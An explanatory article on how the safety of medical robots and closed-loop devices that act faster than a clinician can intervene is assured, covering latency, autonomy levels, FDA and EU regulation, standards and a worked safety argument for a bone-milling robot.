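# Safety assurance for medical robots that act faster than a clinician can intervene

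## Medical robots that act before a clinician can stop them

Some medical devices measure a patient's condition, compute a response and carry it out without anyone approving it. An implanted defibrillator shocks a heart that is in a lethal rhythm. An insulin pump with a glucose sensor adjusts its dose through the night. A vision-correction laser checks the eye's position before each pulse. Most surgical robots still copy the movements of a surgeon's hands, but a few now perform single steps of an operation on their own, such as milling bone to a plan.

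Safety assurance means showing that a medical robot is acceptably safe. For most medical equipment, this depends partly on a clinician who can see a mistake and correct it. When a robot acts faster than a clinician can respond, developers and regulators must rely more on tests, mathematical proofs about the control algorithm, clinical trials and protections inside the machine.

### The control loop

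These devices share a structure that engineers call closed-loop control, in which the device repeatedly measures a result, compares it with a target and adjusts its own action. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance for manufacturers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), names the technical parts. A sensor takes the measurement. A control algorithm, or controller, uses the measurements to determine the device's next action. An actuator, such as a pump, a motor or a laser, carries out that action. The patient completes the loop, because the body responds to the actuator and the sensor measures the response.

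A control cycle is one pass around the loop. Suppose the sensor of an automatic insulin system reports a glucose level of 180 milligrams per decilitre and the target is 120. The controller computes the difference of 60, allows for the insulin already delivered, and sets a new delivery rate. The pump delivers insulin at that rate, the patient's glucose changes, and the next reading starts the next cycle.

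Cycle time is the interval between one measurement and the next. It differs from latency, which is the time from a change in the patient to the device's response to that change, and which can span several cycles. *A hybrid 2D/4D‐MRI methodology using simultaneous multislice imaging for radiotherapy guidance* (2022) breaks down the latency of a radiation machine that follows a moving tumour on magnetic resonance images:

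τ_min = T_signal + T_proc + T_MLC

Here T_signal is the time to acquire the signal, T_proc is the time to find the target in the image and compute the new beam shape, and T_MLC is the time the multileaf collimator, a set of movable metal leaves around the beam, needs to take up that shape. A faster processor shortens only T_proc. The average latency is longer by half the time it takes to acquire one image, because the tumour keeps moving between images and the latest position gets older until the next one arrives. Latency can be broken down in the same way for any device in this field.

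Devices also differ in what their loops measure. FDA defines a physiologic closed-loop device as one that automatically adjusts the delivery of a drug, gas, fluid or energy based on a measurement of the patient's body. Its examples include anaesthesia machines that set the dose from brain activity, ventilators that set oxygen from blood saturation, and systems that infuse fluid or drugs according to blood pressure. The loop inside a surgical robot usually controls the position of the robot's own tool. A milling robot can keep its cutter precisely on the planned path without measuring the condition of the surrounding tissue.

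### Intervention time

Intervention time is the time a person needs to notice a wrong action, decide and stop it. As a sum:

T_int = t_notice + t_decide + t_stop

The last term covers both the time the person takes to move, such as lifting a foot off a pedal, and the time the machine takes to stop. A person watching the device can prevent the injury only if T_int is shorter than T_harm, the time from the wrong action to the injury.

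If a cutting tool moving at 20 mm/s leaves its intended path and the person watching takes 0.5 to 1 second to react, the tool travels 10 to 20 mm, plus the braking distance. These round numbers are illustrative and do not describe a particular product. At that speed, the tool would reach a nerve 2 mm beyond the planned edge of the cut in 0.1 second. For human reaction alone to keep the tool within those 2 mm, its speed could not exceed 4 mm/s with the faster observer or 2 mm/s with the slower one. An automatic monitor that checks the tool's position every 10 milliseconds and immediately shuts off the power would let it travel about 0.2 mm further, plus the braking distance.

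The assumed reaction time is also optimistic, because it applies to an alert person who is already looking at the right spot when a visible deviation begins. A tool can err out of sight behind bone or under blood, and a wrong dose of an anaesthetic involves no visible movement. In those cases t_notice makes up most of the sum and may last minutes.

Slowing these devices to a human pace would often defeat their purpose. A defibrillator, for example, would save few people if it had to wait for a cardiologist's approval. FDA lists several benefits of physiologic closed-loop devices, including safe and effective delivery when time constraints make manual control unsuitable.

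### Devices in use, from milliseconds to hours

Laser vision correction has the shortest response times. An excimer laser reshapes the cornea with rapid ultraviolet pulses while the eye keeps moving slightly. *A novel scale for anxiety-related fixation instability during laser in situ keratomileusis* (2025) describes the eye tracker in one such laser, the WaveLight EX500. The tracker takes images at 1050 Hz, just under a millisecond apart, and is synchronised at 500 Hz. Its latency can be as short as 2.5 milliseconds. Before releasing a pulse, the system captures and processes an image, then verifies the eye's position with the next image.

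That last check makes the scheme closed-loop. Open-loop trackers do not account for eye movement during image capture and processing, according to *Eye-Tracker-Guided Non-Mechanical Excimer Laser Assisted Penetrating Keratoplasty* (2013). Trackers need such speeds, according to the same paper, because they must react in less time than a typical eye movement takes, so that the next shot lands before the eye has moved appreciably. At 500 pulses a second, between 250 and 500 pulses would reach the cornea during the human reaction time assumed above, so the surgeon can halt the treatment but cannot judge individual pulses.

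Radiotherapy that follows breathing is slower by a factor of about fifty or more. A tumour in the lung or liver moves with every breath, and the CyberKnife, a radiation source on a robotic arm, steers its beam to follow it. A stereo camera tracks three light-emitting markers on the patient's body at 26 Hz, according to *A glimpse into the CyberKnife robotic radiosurgery system* (2026). The camera cannot detect the tumour itself, so the system uses a correlation model to estimate the tumour's position from the markers' movement. *Respiratory motion prediction based on deep artificial neural networks in CyberKnife system* (2022) reports that X-ray images update this model every one to six minutes and that the system has a latency of 115 milliseconds.

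If a tumour swings 10 mm to either side of its middle position during a four-second breath, its top speed is 2π × 10 / 4, or about 16 mm/s, so a beam that is 115 milliseconds late would trail it by up to 1.8 mm. The CyberKnife therefore predicts where the tumour will be once the arm has responded, and aims there. Machines that reshape the beam with metal leaves have longer delays. *Real‐time high spatial resolution dose verification in stereotactic motion adaptive arc radiotherapy* (2018) gives about 230 milliseconds for one of them, so without prediction its beam would trail the same tumour by up to 3.6 mm. Magnetic resonance images arrive only four or eight times a second, so the prediction has to reach even further ahead. The filter in *Dosimetric evaluation of MRI‐guided multi‐leaf collimator tracking and trailing* (2021) computes positions up to 500 milliseconds ahead.

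Prediction almost removes the delay as long as the patient breathes regularly, but after a cough the beam may briefly miss the tumour. An attentive person reacts in about half a second, so these machines are not always much quicker than their operators. The repetition also rules out manual control, because nobody could steer a beam by hand with millimetre accuracy through hundreds of breaths.

An implanted defibrillator reads the heart's electrical signal through a lead and classifies the rhythm largely from the timing of the beats. If a dangerously fast rhythm persists over a run of beats, the device charges a capacitor and delivers a shock. Detection and charging each typically take several seconds. This is much slower than the eye laser, but no clinician is in the room, and the patient may already be unconscious. Even a patient who is awake and well has no practical way to stop a mistaken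 shock.

Some surgical robots cut to a plan in an operating room full of people. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes several of them. For the TSolution One, a robot for knee and hip surgery, planning software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. With the AquaBeam, the surgeon plans the removal of prostate tissue on ultrasound and endoscope images, and the robot then removes it with a waterjet, without heat. Although staff are present and the whole task may be long, the time available to intervene depends, as in the worked example, on how fast the tool moves and how far it is from the nearest structure that must not be damaged.

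The same review includes the TMINI, a handheld tool for knee surgery that automatically compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. The surgeon holds the tool throughout but neither orders nor checks these corrections.

Automatic insulin delivery is at the slow end of the range. The system revises its dose every few minutes, and insulin delivered under the skin takes much longer to reach its full effect. An awake user who notices a wrong dose has time to eat sugar or suspend the pump. When the user is asleep, T_int extends until an alarm wakes them or they wake in the morning, and dangerously low blood sugar can develop well before then. Even a slow action can therefore cause harm before anyone notices and intervenes.

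### Three forms of human oversight

The phrase "a human in the loop" does not specify what the human does. The technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1, summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022), describes autonomy in medical electrical equipment by four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. A person or a machine can perform each function, and the main forms of oversight differ in which functions the person keeps.

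Clinicians can keep the final choice by approving each action. For instance, the device proposes a needle position and does nothing until the clinician accepts it. This gives the strongest protection against errors that a clinician can recognise, because it removes the time pressure. It works only where actions are few and the patient can wait, so it is unsuitable for individual eye laser pulses or defibrillator shocks.

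When a clinician supervises with a stop control, the device selects and executes actions while the clinician monitors it and interrupts if something looks wrong. Safety then depends on whether T_int is shorter than T_harm. It may well be shorter when a robot places stitches slowly in open view, but not when a surgeon supervises a fast cutter 2 mm from a nerve. In that case, a stop button does little more than limit damage that has already begun. Sustaining attention over long, uneventful periods is a further difficulty.

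Clinicians can set limits before the device acts. A physician programs the heart rate above which a defibrillator may treat, a surgeon marks the volume of bone that a robot may remove, and a diabetes team sets a maximum insulin dose. The device enforces these limits at its own speed, so enforcement doesn't depend on human reaction time. But the protection is limited by the foresight of the person who set the limit and the accuracy of the measurements the device uses to obey it. For example, a boundary marked on a scan protects the patient only if the robot has correctly matched the scan to the patient's body.

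Most real devices combine these forms, which makes them easy to misdescribe. Lee and colleagues observe that the more autonomous surgical robots now on the market mitigate risk by having the surgeon review and decide which automated actions or strategies the robot should execute. With a milling robot, the surgeon approves the final shape of the cavity, not each of the many movements the robot makes to cut it. For those movements, the surgeon has set a limit beforehand and is watching with a stop control.

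### Levels of surgical autonomy

Surgical robots are usually ranked by their level of autonomy. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels modelled on the car industry's existing levels for automated driving. Lee and colleagues later used a closely related scale, which starts at Level 1, to sort FDA-cleared robots. They screened 37,981 database records up to December 2023 and found 49 distinct surgical robots with a clearance since 2015, including 15 older systems cleared for new capabilities.

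| Level | Division of work according to Yang and colleagues | Example | Robots in the count of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | Teleoperated robot, with or without scaling of the hand movements | Not part of their scale |
| 1, robot assistance | The human has continuous control, and the robot gives mechanical guidance | Virtual fixtures, which constrain the tool's movement | 42 (86%) |
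| 2, task autonomy | The human starts a specific task, and the robot performs it | Running suture at a place the surgeon indicates | 4 (8%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies, and the human selects or approves one | Powered leg prosthesis that adjusts to the wearer's intended movement | 3 (6%) |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" under an attending surgeon | 0 |
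| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation without a human | None; the authors called it science fiction | 0 |

In the table, the step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for intervention time. Yang and colleagues describe this as a change from continuous to discrete control. Up to Level 1, the surgeon's hands drive the motion, and the surgeon can generally stop the tool by holding still. From Level 2 on, the robot continues its task until it finishes or someone interrupts it.

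A purely teleoperated robot such as the da Vinci is Level 0 on the scale of Yang and colleagues, but at least Level 1 on that of Lee and colleagues. The figure of 86% at Level 1 therefore includes both robots that only copy the surgeon and robots that guide the surgeon's hand. The count also ends in 2023, and no later one has clearly replaced it. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of January 2026, still repeats the 86% and the 6%. It also describes the Level 3 group as capable of tasks such as suturing, but the three robots in that group mill bone, guide prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

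Authors also disagree about which level a given machine belongs to, which shows how loosely the levels apply to actual machines. *Surgery 4.0*, from August 2026, puts laser vision correction and autonomous bone milling at Level 4, because the machine performs the programmed sequence on tissue while the surgeon supervises. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling TSolution One at Level 3. Their placement fits the original definitions better, since Level 4 requires the robot to make medical decisions, and a robot that executes a plan the surgeon has validated does not do so.

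A more basic gap is that the levels rank how much of the deciding the machine does, not how quickly it acts, so they don't show whether anyone could stop a wrong action. The eye laser makes no medical decision in the sense of Level 4, but it leaves the surgeon no time to correct a pulse. A future robot that planned an entire operation but moved at 1 mm/s, far from any vital structure, would rank much higher and might be easier to stop. Lee and colleagues similarly acknowledge that levels of autonomy do not capture all of the risk, which depends on the procedure.

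### How the FDA describes the problem

In August 2026 Heather Agler, deputy director of the FDA office responsible for surgical and infection control devices, presented the agency's perspective in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*. She defined autonomous medical devices as those that can perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention (Agler, 2026). Her examples were insulin pumps that adjust delivery automatically, implantable cardiac devices that detect and correct abnormal rhythms, imaging systems that help identify abnormalities, and surgical robots with autonomous assistance features.

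The definition is broad enough to cover both software that marks a suspicious spot on an image, which leaves a doctor time to disagree, and a cardiac device that delivers a shock, which does not. Agler's list of risks partly makes up for this breadth by including errors that the machine carries out before its user can step in to correct them. She also listed devices that fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or unexpected patient states, clinicians who defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and operators who lose track of the patient's condition because they interact less with the device.

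These risks compound one another, because an operator who has lost track of the patient takes longer to notice an error. A device that was slow enough to supervise on the first day of use may therefore be too fast to supervise after a year of smooth operation. Agler gave no response times and no threshold at which a device is too fast to supervise. The mitigations she proposed were kinds of evidence: user tests, bench tests, animal and clinical studies, measurements of precision and accuracy, and algorithm validation.

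The FDA has since moved towards more specific expectations. In late September 2026 it released a 50-page draft guidance on what manufacturers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit before marketing them. The draft includes criteria for system stability and latency, and for instrument motion and position control (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). The FDA is still gathering views on robots with autonomous or remotely operated functions. It scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 to better understand user experience and exchange ideas that support the evaluation of benefits and risks (FDA, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities*, 2026).

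Stability and latency are properties that an engineer can measure or, under stated assumptions, prove, but they do not establish that a device is safe or has a clinical benefit. A stable controller keeps the quantity it controls near its target after a small disturbance. A safe device exposes patients and staff to no more than an acceptable risk of harm in conditions of actual use. A device has a clinical benefit if patients fare better with it than they would with the alternative treatment.

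## What regulators require and how developers argue that a device is safe

To bring a device onto the US market, a manufacturer must give the FDA reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, which a proof of stability alone would not provide. The evidence required depends on the device's risk class. Class I contains simple products such as bandages, few of which the FDA reviews before sale. Closed-loop devices and surgical robots generally belong to Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (highest risk). The class largely determines which of three main routes to market the manufacturer must take.

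### Three routes to the US market

Most surgical robots reach the market through the 510(k) route, named after the section of the law that created it. The manufacturer names a predicate, a similar device that is already legally on the market, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must submit data showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA's decision, called clearance, is therefore based on a comparison with the predicate. The trade site Surgical Robotics Technology points out that clearance doesn't guarantee better outcomes for patients.

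The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no suitable predicate. The manufacturer must show that the general rules for all devices, together with any special controls, provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Special controls are requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device, such as a particular bench test or a training programme. The AquaBeam, the waterjet robot for prostate tissue, entered the US market this way in 2017. A successful De Novo request creates a new device type, and later manufacturers can use the first device as their predicate.

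Premarket approval, or PMA, is the most demanding route and applies to most Class III devices. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective with evidence specific to that device, normally including clinical trials. Implanted defibrillators and lasers used for vision correction take this route. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's agreement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

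A 510(k) can also require new studies in people. According to a company press release (SS Innovations, 2026), the FDA asked for additional information about the SSi Mantra, a surgical robot that the company wants to sell in the United States for gallbladder removal. The company sent results from an expanded clinical study that also tested human factors, meaning whether the intended users can operate the robot without dangerous mistakes. It also submitted a bridging study from a hospital in Colombia and expects a decision in early 2027.

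Once a robot is on the market, its manufacturer can use the same route to add operations. Medtronic (2026) announced in November that the FDA had cleared its Hugo robot for general surgery, including gallbladder removal, gastric bypass and hernia repair. Before that, the robot's use in the United States was limited to urology.

### Why equivalence fits added autonomy badly

A predicate device's safety record reflects the performance of both the machine and its user. When a surgeon steers a robot by hand, the surgeon corrects some of the robot's errors before they injure anyone. Nobody counts those corrections, so the recorded rate of patient harm doesn't show how often the machine made errors.

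Suppose that a teleoperated robot moves an instrument wrongly in 1 of 100 operations, and that the surgeon corrects 99 of every 100 errors in time. The remaining errors injure patients in 1 of 10,000 operations. The manufacturer then adds a function that performs the same movement automatically, too fast for anyone to correct. If the robot errs as often as before, the injury rate rises to 1 in 100, although the arms, motors and instruments haven't changed. A comparison of hardware would miss the loss of the surgeon's corrections.

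Predicates can also form a chain. A robot that holds a tool steady may serve as the predicate for one that guides the surgeon's hand, which may then serve as the predicate for one that makes a brief cut by itself. The last device has little in common with the first, even though each step may look small.

The law does let reviewers break the chain. If they decide that the automatic function raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, they must refuse equivalence, and the manufacturer has to use De Novo or PMA. Much depends on how they interpret "different questions". They can also demand clinical data within a 510(k), as they apparently did for the SSi Mantra. The 510(k) route can therefore accommodate some autonomy, but the comparison with an earlier device becomes less informative as the user does less.

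SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argued in a 2025 white paper that current device classes were designed for products with fixed functions and do not suit surgical tools that combine hardware with artificial intelligence.

### The 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices

The FDA's most detailed advice on automatic treatment is its 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices. It applies to these devices whichever route they take to market, but it isn't binding, and a manufacturer may choose another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA says parts of the guidance may apply to active implants such as pacemakers, but warns that these may raise further considerations, such as long-term use. The guidance doesn't cover a surgical robot whose loop controls only the position of its own tool.

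Manufacturers influenced the scope of the FDA's final guidance. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the device company Becton, Dickinson asked the agency to include machines that warm or cool patients, and that the FDA added them as an example.

The core of the guidance is a list of hazards that a manufacturer should analyse, grouped under patient, device and use.

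The first patient-related hazard is variation in response to treatment. The same dose can affect two patients differently, or one patient differently as a disease progresses or as the body's daily rhythm changes. Disturbances such as a meal, a change of position or another drug can add to this variation. FDA recommends that manufacturers establish the range of variation for normal and worst-case clinical conditions. They should also consider the treatment's effects on quantities the device doesn't control, such as the fall in blood pressure that an anaesthetic can cause. If two automatic devices treat the same patient, each may disturb the other's control loop.

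One of these recommendations is that manufacturers identify how the device's decisions differ from current care. For example, a clinician may adjust a treatment after assessing the whole patient, and that assessment is lost if the device uses a single measurement.

Device-related hazards include noise from movement, inaccurate sensors, lost communication, cyberattacks, delays and a pump that delivers a different amount from the one the controller ordered. Parts that the FDA has already cleared also need a fresh assessment. For example, a blood pressure monitor that is accurate enough for a nurse to read may be too inaccurate to control an infusion. The FDA recommends that manufacturers check recalls and incident reports for such parts and watch for later changes by their suppliers. Industry suggested some of the sensor risks in the final text. Al-Faruque reports that GE asked to include calibration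 drift and Medtronic's respiratory business asked to include sensor failure.

FDA names four use-related hazards that arise because the user's role becomes more passive. Two of them, automation bias (deferring to the machine) and loss of situational awareness (losing track of the patient), are risks that Agler also listed. The others are complacency (watching a machine less often or less carefully because it seems reliable) and skill degradation (gradually forgetting how to do the task by hand). All four can lengthen intervention time. For example, a nurse who has not set a dose manually for a year takes longer to decide on the right one.

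These errors are hard to predict before people use the device in realistic conditions. The agency therefore recommends that manufacturers who run clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur and when the device enters its fallback mode, in which automatic control has ended. The guidance also includes advice on designing and testing control algorithms and on fallback modes.

The guidance covers machine learning in much less detail. The FDA states that it does not intend to give specific recommendations on it and advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plan with the agency before they apply. Manufacturers should still describe the model, how they trained it, how they separated training data from test data, and why the patients in those data represent the patients the device will treat. Reviewers can learn from this description how a learned policy (a controller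 trained from examples or trial and error) was developed, but it sets no standard for how well that controller must perform.

The FDA has since begun to consider generative AI in medical devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency put forward a risk scale for discussion in August, with one axis running from purely informational output to fully autonomous action. The FDA's discussion paper is explicitly neither draft nor final guidance. Searches for newer documents may need a different term, because FDA pages may now use "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" under an executive order.

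### The 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots

Surgical robots had no comparable document until the draft guidance of September 2026. Medmarc, which insures medical device companies, reports in *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) that the draft appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre. The draft contains recommendations for clinical and non-clinical testing. According to Kelly, its topics include visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training, as well as the criteria for stability, latency and motion control.

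The FDA's recommendations apply to teleoperated, software-controlled systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. They exclude autonomous robots, remotely operated robots (those with a console outside the patient's operating room), and interventional catheters, which physicians guide through blood vessels. According to Medmarc, the agency says some of the recommendations may still be relevant to autonomous and remotely operated systems.

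The boundary may be hard to apply. A bone-milling robot seems to fall within the scope because a surgeon supervises it, but it could count as autonomous because it cuts by itself. How the FDA resolves this matters most for robots that perform single steps without a hand on the controls, because some are already in use.

The FDA put the final version of the document among its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

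Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to change its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices. According to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, they want the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance and address questions about animal testing and simulation. In a letter of 23 November 2026 listed by Targeted News Service, the Advanced Medical Technology Association, a trade group, urged the agency to make the guidance "more risk based and less prescriptive".

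The request to let manufacturers choose their own tests has some merit, since a fixed list can miss the particular danger of an unusual design. But if every manufacturer chooses its own tests, reviewers and hospitals will find it harder to compare robots.

The FDA left autonomous robots out of its draft, but the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which is in the same government department, is funding their development. On 6 August 2026, it announced awards of up to $175.3 million over five years. Medmarc reports that the money will support robots that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels, as well as microrobots. A stroke robot that steers a catheter autonomously would fall outside the draft both because it is autonomous and because it uses a catheter. Its developers could borrow individual tests from the draft, but would have to work out with the FDA what a complete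 application should contain.

The FDA took up this gap in its public workshop of 2 and 3 December 2026. According to Medmarc, the programme covered terminology, the main technical considerations, the probable benefits and risks of autonomous and remote operation, and future policy. The inclusion of terminology suggests that the discussion is at an early stage. The FDA invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the general public, and did not present the workshop as a step that would set requirements.

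### What the technical standards require

Committees of engineers, clinicians and officials write technical standards that supply much of the detail regulators leave open. Manufacturers can generally choose whether to follow these standards, unless a law adopts them. In February 2026, for instance, the US quality rules for device manufacturers incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management.

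ISO 14971 is the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Manufacturers who follow it identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, reduce them, and keep checking their estimates once the device is in use. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability can be split in two:

P_harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, such as a cutter moving towards a nerve. P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm. If P1 is 1 in 1,000 operations and P2 is 1 in 10, harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 operations. Human supervision mostly reduces P2, because an attentive person can stop the cutter before it reaches the nerve. When a device is too fast for a person to stop, P2 rises towards 1, and the manufacturer has to reduce P1 or add an automatic protection.

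ISO 14971 ranks the ways to reduce risk. Safe design comes first, protective measures such as automatic cut-offs second, and warnings and training last. Manufacturers must define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard does not set a maximum. Two companies can therefore both follow it and accept different risks.

IEC 60601-1-10 applies to the development of physiologic closed-loop controllers. Manufacturers must specify how the controlled quantity should respond, for instance how quickly it should settle and how far it may overshoot its target. They must also analyse the disturbances that could prevent that response. The standard also defines the fallback mode. The FDA recommends this standard, or an equivalent method, together with ISO 14971.

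IEC 80601-2-77 is a safety standard for surgical robots. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) describes it from the draft, shortly before the standard was published. Chinzei led the group that wrote the standard but did not speak for the group. The standard covers robots that place or move invasive instruments, such as the da Vinci and bone-milling robots, but excludes the CyberKnife because only radiation enters the patient's body.

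The draft standard's central requirements concerned essential performance, the performance a device needs in order to be safe. Degradation of the information the surgeon needs, or of control over the instrument's motion, must not create an unacceptable risk. The draft left out methods for testing accuracy and had no requirements specific to robots with some autonomy. Chinzei explained that the field needed more experience before autonomy could enter a mandatory standard.

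The standard relies heavily on people. During keyhole surgery, the surgeon watches the camera image and cannot see the robot's arms outside the patient, so the standard allows an assistant surgeon or a nurse to watch the arms and react if they might trap or strike someone. This is reasonable when the arms are slow and in plain view, but not when a fast cutter is working close to a nerve.

IEC TR 60601-4-1 deals with autonomy itself, but it is a technical report, so manufacturers don't have to follow it. It defines autonomy and degree of autonomy and offers three methods for estimating the degree. It gives no rule for converting results between methods, and it doesn't derive a level of risk from the degree of autonomy. Chinzei considered it one of the report's most important messages that risk does not necessarily rise or fall with the degree of autonomy.

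According to the same report, autonomy does not create new hazards but can create new ways for a hazardous situation to arise. A spinning cutter near an artery is a hazard whoever steers it, but when the robot steers it, the cutter may also move closer while the surgeon has lost track of what the robot is doing.

### European law

In the European Union, manufacturers must meet the safety and performance requirements of the Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices, and no central agency approves them. The EU has no separate route like the 510(k). A manufacturer can use clinical data from an equivalent device, but must still show that its own device meets the requirements.

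Rule 22 of the regulation puts a treatment device in Class III, the highest, if it has a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient. The rule's examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. Because the rule covers only devices with a diagnostic function, a robot that mills bone to a surgeon's plan would normally be in a lower class, even if it moves too fast for anyone to stop.

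The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for devices that contain AI. Such a device generally counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and interrupt it, for example with a stop button that halts it in a safe state. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, its autonomy and the context of use.

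Article 14 is difficult to satisfy literally when a device acts within milliseconds, as an eye laser does. A manufacturer could argue that limits set by a clinician in advance are a proportionate form of oversight, because the article allows measures built into the system. It is not yet clear whether notified bodies will accept this argument for a device that nobody can interrupt in time. The article applies only to AI systems. A controller that follows fixed equations written by engineers can be just as fast but may not count as one.

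The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

### How a safety argument is built

An application to a regulator can contain thousands of pages of test reports, calculations and clinical results. A safety argument connects them. The developer starts with a claim, such as "the pump does not deliver an overdose", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support. The developer must also state why the evidence supports the claim and what assumptions that depends on. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step instead of judging the whole application at once.

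The FDA has used this approach with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The causes included software errors, confusing controls, and mechanical and electrical failures. In guidance finalized in 2014, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, the agency recommended that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case, another name for a safety argument.

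This precedent already extends to some automatic treatment. If a closed-loop device uses an infusion pump as its actuator, FDA refers the manufacturer to the infusion pump guidance. An automatic anaesthesia system could therefore need a safety argument for its pump, and that argument would have to account for an algorithm, rather than a nurse, changing the infusion rate, perhaps every few seconds.

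A safety argument can also create false confidence. The people who write it usually work for the company that wants to sell the device, and they may look for evidence that supports what they already believe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Developers can guard against this by writing down what evidence would disprove each claim and asking someone independent to look for it.

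### A worked claim: the tool does not cut the vessel

Suppose a robot mills bone beside an artery, following a plan that a surgeon has approved. The developer claims that the tool does not cut the artery. To make this claim testable, the developer has to specify which patients and which operation it covers, how old the scan may be and how fast the cutter may move. The evidence will support the claim only under those conditions.

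The plan keeps the cut at least 3 mm away from the artery. Several errors can use up this margin, and in normal operation the developer needs

e_scan + e_reg + e_move + e_track < 3 mm

Here e_scan is the error in the artery's position on the scan, and e_reg is the error in matching the scan to the patient's body (registration). e_move is how far the artery may have shifted since registration, and e_track is how far the cutter may stray from its planned path. With invented but plausible limits of 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 mm, the sum is 2.3 mm.

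If the controller fails, a separate monitor cuts the power once the cutter strays more than 0.3 mm. If the monitor checks every 10 milliseconds, a cutter moving at 20 mm/s can travel up to 0.2 mm further before the next check, and braking might take another 0.2 mm. The total rises to 2.7 mm, which is still within the margin.

Each of these numbers becomes a sub-claim, and the surgeon's marking of the artery adds one more.

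| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon has marked the whole artery on the scan | Studies of how often surgeons miss or misplace a vessel; a second person's check | A person, clinical data |
| The scan shows the artery within 0.5 mm of its true position | Scans of test objects with known dimensions | Tests |
| Registration is accurate to 1.0 mm | Bench measurements; the surgeon touches known points on the bone to check | Tests, a person |
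| The artery has moved by no more than 0.5 mm | Measurements during real operations | Clinical data |
| The controller keeps the cutter within 0.3 mm of its path | Mathematical proof; measurements that confirm its assumptions about the machine | Proof, tests |
| The monitor stops the cutter within a further 0.4 mm | Deliberately caused faults at full speed | Tests |

Only one row contains a proof, and that row also needs tests. The proof is about equations that model the motors, the arm and the cutter. If hard bone deflects the cutter more than the equations allow, the proof still holds for the equations but no longer describes the machine. The proof also cannot correct wrong information about where the patient's anatomy is. If registration is off by 2 mm instead of 1 mm, the sum in normal operation reaches 3.3 mm, and the cutter can touch the artery even when it is exactly where the controller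 has calculated it should be.

The simple sum assumes the worst case, in which every error points towards the artery. If the errors are independent and point in random directions, a developer might combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 1.3 mm instead of 2.3 mm. The smaller figure would justify a narrower margin and let the surgeon remove more bone. But the developer has to show that the errors are independent and accept that the total will sometimes exceed 1.3 mm. Errors are not independent if they share a cause, such as a patient moving after registration, which may shift the artery and upset the tracking at the same moment.

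Probabilities show where further work would help most. The chance that at least one sub-claim fails is no greater than the sum of their individual chances of failure, whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose the marking is wrong in 1 of 500 operations, the scan in 1 of 10,000, registration in 1 of 200, and the limit on the artery's movement in 1 of 1,000, and that the controller never fails, so the monitor never has to act. The sum is then 0.0081, or about 1 in 120. This is an upper limit on the chance of a cut, because not every failure would lead to one. A better controller couldn't lower this limit, but halving the registration failures would lower it to about 1 in 180.

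This argument cannot rely on the surgeon to stop the cutter if something looks wrong. In normal operation, 0.7 mm of the margin can remain unused, and at 20 mm/s the cutter crosses that distance in 0.035 seconds, which is faster than any surgeon can react. The argument can rely on the surgeon for the marking and the registration check, which happen before cutting begins.

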